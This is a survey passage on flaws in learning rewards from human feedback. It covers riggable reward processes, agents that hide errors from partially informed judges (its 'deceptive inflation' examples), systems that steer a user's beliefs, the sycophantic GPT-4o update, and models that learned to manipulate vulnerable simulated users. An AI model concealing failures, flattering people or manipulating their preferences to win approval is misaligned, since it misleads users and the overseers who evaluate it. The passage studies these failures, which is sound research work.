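Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. Their remedy is to have it maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so wouldn't help it learn what the note would otherwise have contained.

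In this *counterfactual* method, the designer picks a default policy. The correct reward function is the one the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy.

The team tested the idea on a grid of 12 squares. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step costs 0.1 points. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct reward function is the one she would name.

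| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Correct reward | Correct reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
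| The same thing, either career equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four steps on a question whose answer is certain, because only a visit to the mother makes "banker" its official goal. In the second row, it avoids asking. Until it hears an answer, it gives each career half the weight, so the money is still worth 5 points. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and earns nothing whenever the mother would have disagreed with him.

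These scores partly reflect the test's setup. The mother's answer defines the correct reward, and the counterfactual agent is the only one built to follow it. The agents also know how likely each answer is. A real agent would have to predict what people would have said if it had behaved differently, and the designer would have to define precisely what counts as asking them. Armstrong and colleagues also say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Their remedy therefore conflicts with the main attraction of online feedback, that people can change the agent's goal when they see it going wrong.

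### Whether the method of Christiano et al. is riggable

Strictly speaking, the method of Christiano et al. is riggable even if people see everything and never change their minds, because the program fits a single best estimate of the reward.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a won point in Pong is worth 3 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −3. A program that tracks both possibilities calculates an expected value of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. If the agent wins some points and people compare the clips, the program will learn whether the value is 3 or −3, but the average over those two outcomes is still 2.4. The agent can affect whether the program learns the value, but it can't change the expected value. This makes the process uninfluenceable, provided the program has the right model of how people choose.

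In the earlier Pong example, the reward model's estimate instead starts at about 0. It stays there if the agent never wins a point, but moves to 2.4 on average if the agent wins points. The expected reward function therefore depends on the policy, which is the definition of a riggable process.

The Atari agents had little incentive to steer their future feedback. Armstrong's agents plan for the reward function they will have at the end. The Atari agents were instead trained with A2C, which rewards each step using a recent version of the reward model, so they got no direct reward for how a step changed later versions. They could still drift into behaviour that people wrongly approved of, as the grasping robot did.

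The other two routes depend on the people and the task. Following written instructions and watching short clips of Pong was unlikely to change what the contractors wanted, and in most of the games they could see nearly everything that mattered. Neither is a safe assumption for an assistant that works out of sight or talks to the same person for months.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

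Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a judge who sees only part of each run forms a belief about what probably happened, then prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief. If the program treats these answers as comparisons of what actually happened, it learns to reward runs for how good they look to the judge.

In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. It gains 10 points if the installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but if this hides a failure, it loses a further *r* points because the judge dislikes concealment.

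The judge sees only a log. If it mentions the driver and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. These are the expected returns if *r* is 5 and the CUDA installation works half the time:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | As it looks to a judge who suspects a hidden failure with probability 10% | As it looks if the probability is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
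| Stops | 1 | 0 | −7 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |

The agent learns to hide errors when it is trained on the trusting judge's answers. In general, hiding looks best to the judge when the judge's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% here. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than a reference policy and the judge overestimates it by more than the reference.

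A judge's suspicion can also lead the agent to choose a worse policy. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. The judge with 80% suspicion still estimates the return from stopping at −7, but correctly estimates the return from trying openly at −2.5. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid looking as if it had hidden something. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gets less true reward and the judge underestimates that reward by less. Lang and colleagues prove that if each situation always looks the same to the judge, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

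A program can try to correct for what the judge believes. In four tests with simulated judges, the ordinary method never found the best policy. The corrected method found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining test, the agent trained with the corrected method still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the program can learn only an average of the two rewards from the judge's comparisons and may overrate success with errors hidden.

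The correction also requires the designer to know what the judge would believe after seeing each log. If the designer can give the judge a better view, as OpenAI did with its white lines, that avoids the problem.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses real evaluators to compare language models trained on an imperfect reward with models trained on a reward for being correct. Evaluators' approval and their acceptance of wrong answers both rose much more with the imperfect reward. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, led the models to learn to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. The comparison is less clean for question answering, where models trained for correctness gave unconvincing explanations and evaluators often chose "unsure". On programming tasks, the evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

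### Judges whose wishes the agent can change

Giving the judge a better view doesn't help if the agent changes what the judge wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind, and the AI's actions can change that state.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further showing at +100. Which policy is best depends on which Bob does the judging:

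- If Bob judges each moment as he experiences it, two showings break even and three are worth 100 in total. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.
- If Bob judges everything at the end, even a single showing is worth it, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.
- If the system always uses Bob's original reward function, it leaves him alone. But if he already believed in conspiracies when it learned that function, it will keep him that way even if he starts to have doubts.

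Carroll and colleagues liken TAMER to judging behavior at each moment and the method of Christiano et al. to judging it at the end, since people compare clips of behavior that has already happened. They say that both comparisons depend on simplifications. The comparisons also matter little for a contractor watching Pong, whose preferences are unlikely to change during a clip.

Setting γ to 0 protected TAMER agents from reward loops, but it gives only partial protection here. A system that looks one step ahead won't convert Bob if he judges each moment as it comes. But it may choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead would avoid it.

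The team compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. One of them judges the system by the preferences people would have developed without it, much like Armstrong's envelope. This gives up the chance to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which may be the whole point of a therapy chatbot. Another allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing.

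These are invented examples with known reward functions. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often a real system changes what people want.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Researchers often use *sycophancy* more narrowly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for example, defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief.

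OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

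OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the 27th and began restoring the old version the next day.

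The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the company had added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The company admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on its community forum).

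The case shows that approval can be a poor guide to what is good for users, but it is less clear evidence of steering. OpenAI doesn't say whether people rated the model during training, so the model may only have learned from existing ratings which answers people like. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for the update without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

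*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. But OpenAI finds this feedback often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Experiments with users' reactions

Experiments show how a model could learn to manipulate people without lowering its average rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a language model acted as a therapist for simulated users, some of whom were gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and behave harmfully towards them while treating the rest normally, so an average over all users would barely reveal the harm. But the experimenters had written the gullible users' traits into the prompts, and vulnerable people may be harder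 to identify in real life.

Data from a live service show a milder problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models partly on a prediction of whether users would give a response a "Love" reaction. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when this reward had a moderate weight and to 2.8% when it had a high one. The high-weight model sometimes said goodbye over and over, because affectionate farewells had often earned Love reactions. Lowering the weight limited the problem but did not fix the flaw in the reward.

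*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, suggests why goodbyes score so well. Its team found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Users also tend to rate the final answer and not the model's clarifying questions, so a model of their ratings favours long answers over questions. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up ratings had agreed well with the team's main reward model, but, as with the robots of Tien and colleagues, agreement on existing behaviour didn't make the signal safe to maximise.

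*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. Designers can then see which behaviour a model has started to exploit and penalise it. The *CharacterFlywheel* team took the simpler precaution of no longer using predicted ratings as a reward for reinforcement learning and using them only to help rank candidate responses. This optimises the ratings less strongly, but picking the top-ranked response still favours whatever the rating model overvalues, as Gao and colleagues found with best-of-*n* sampling.
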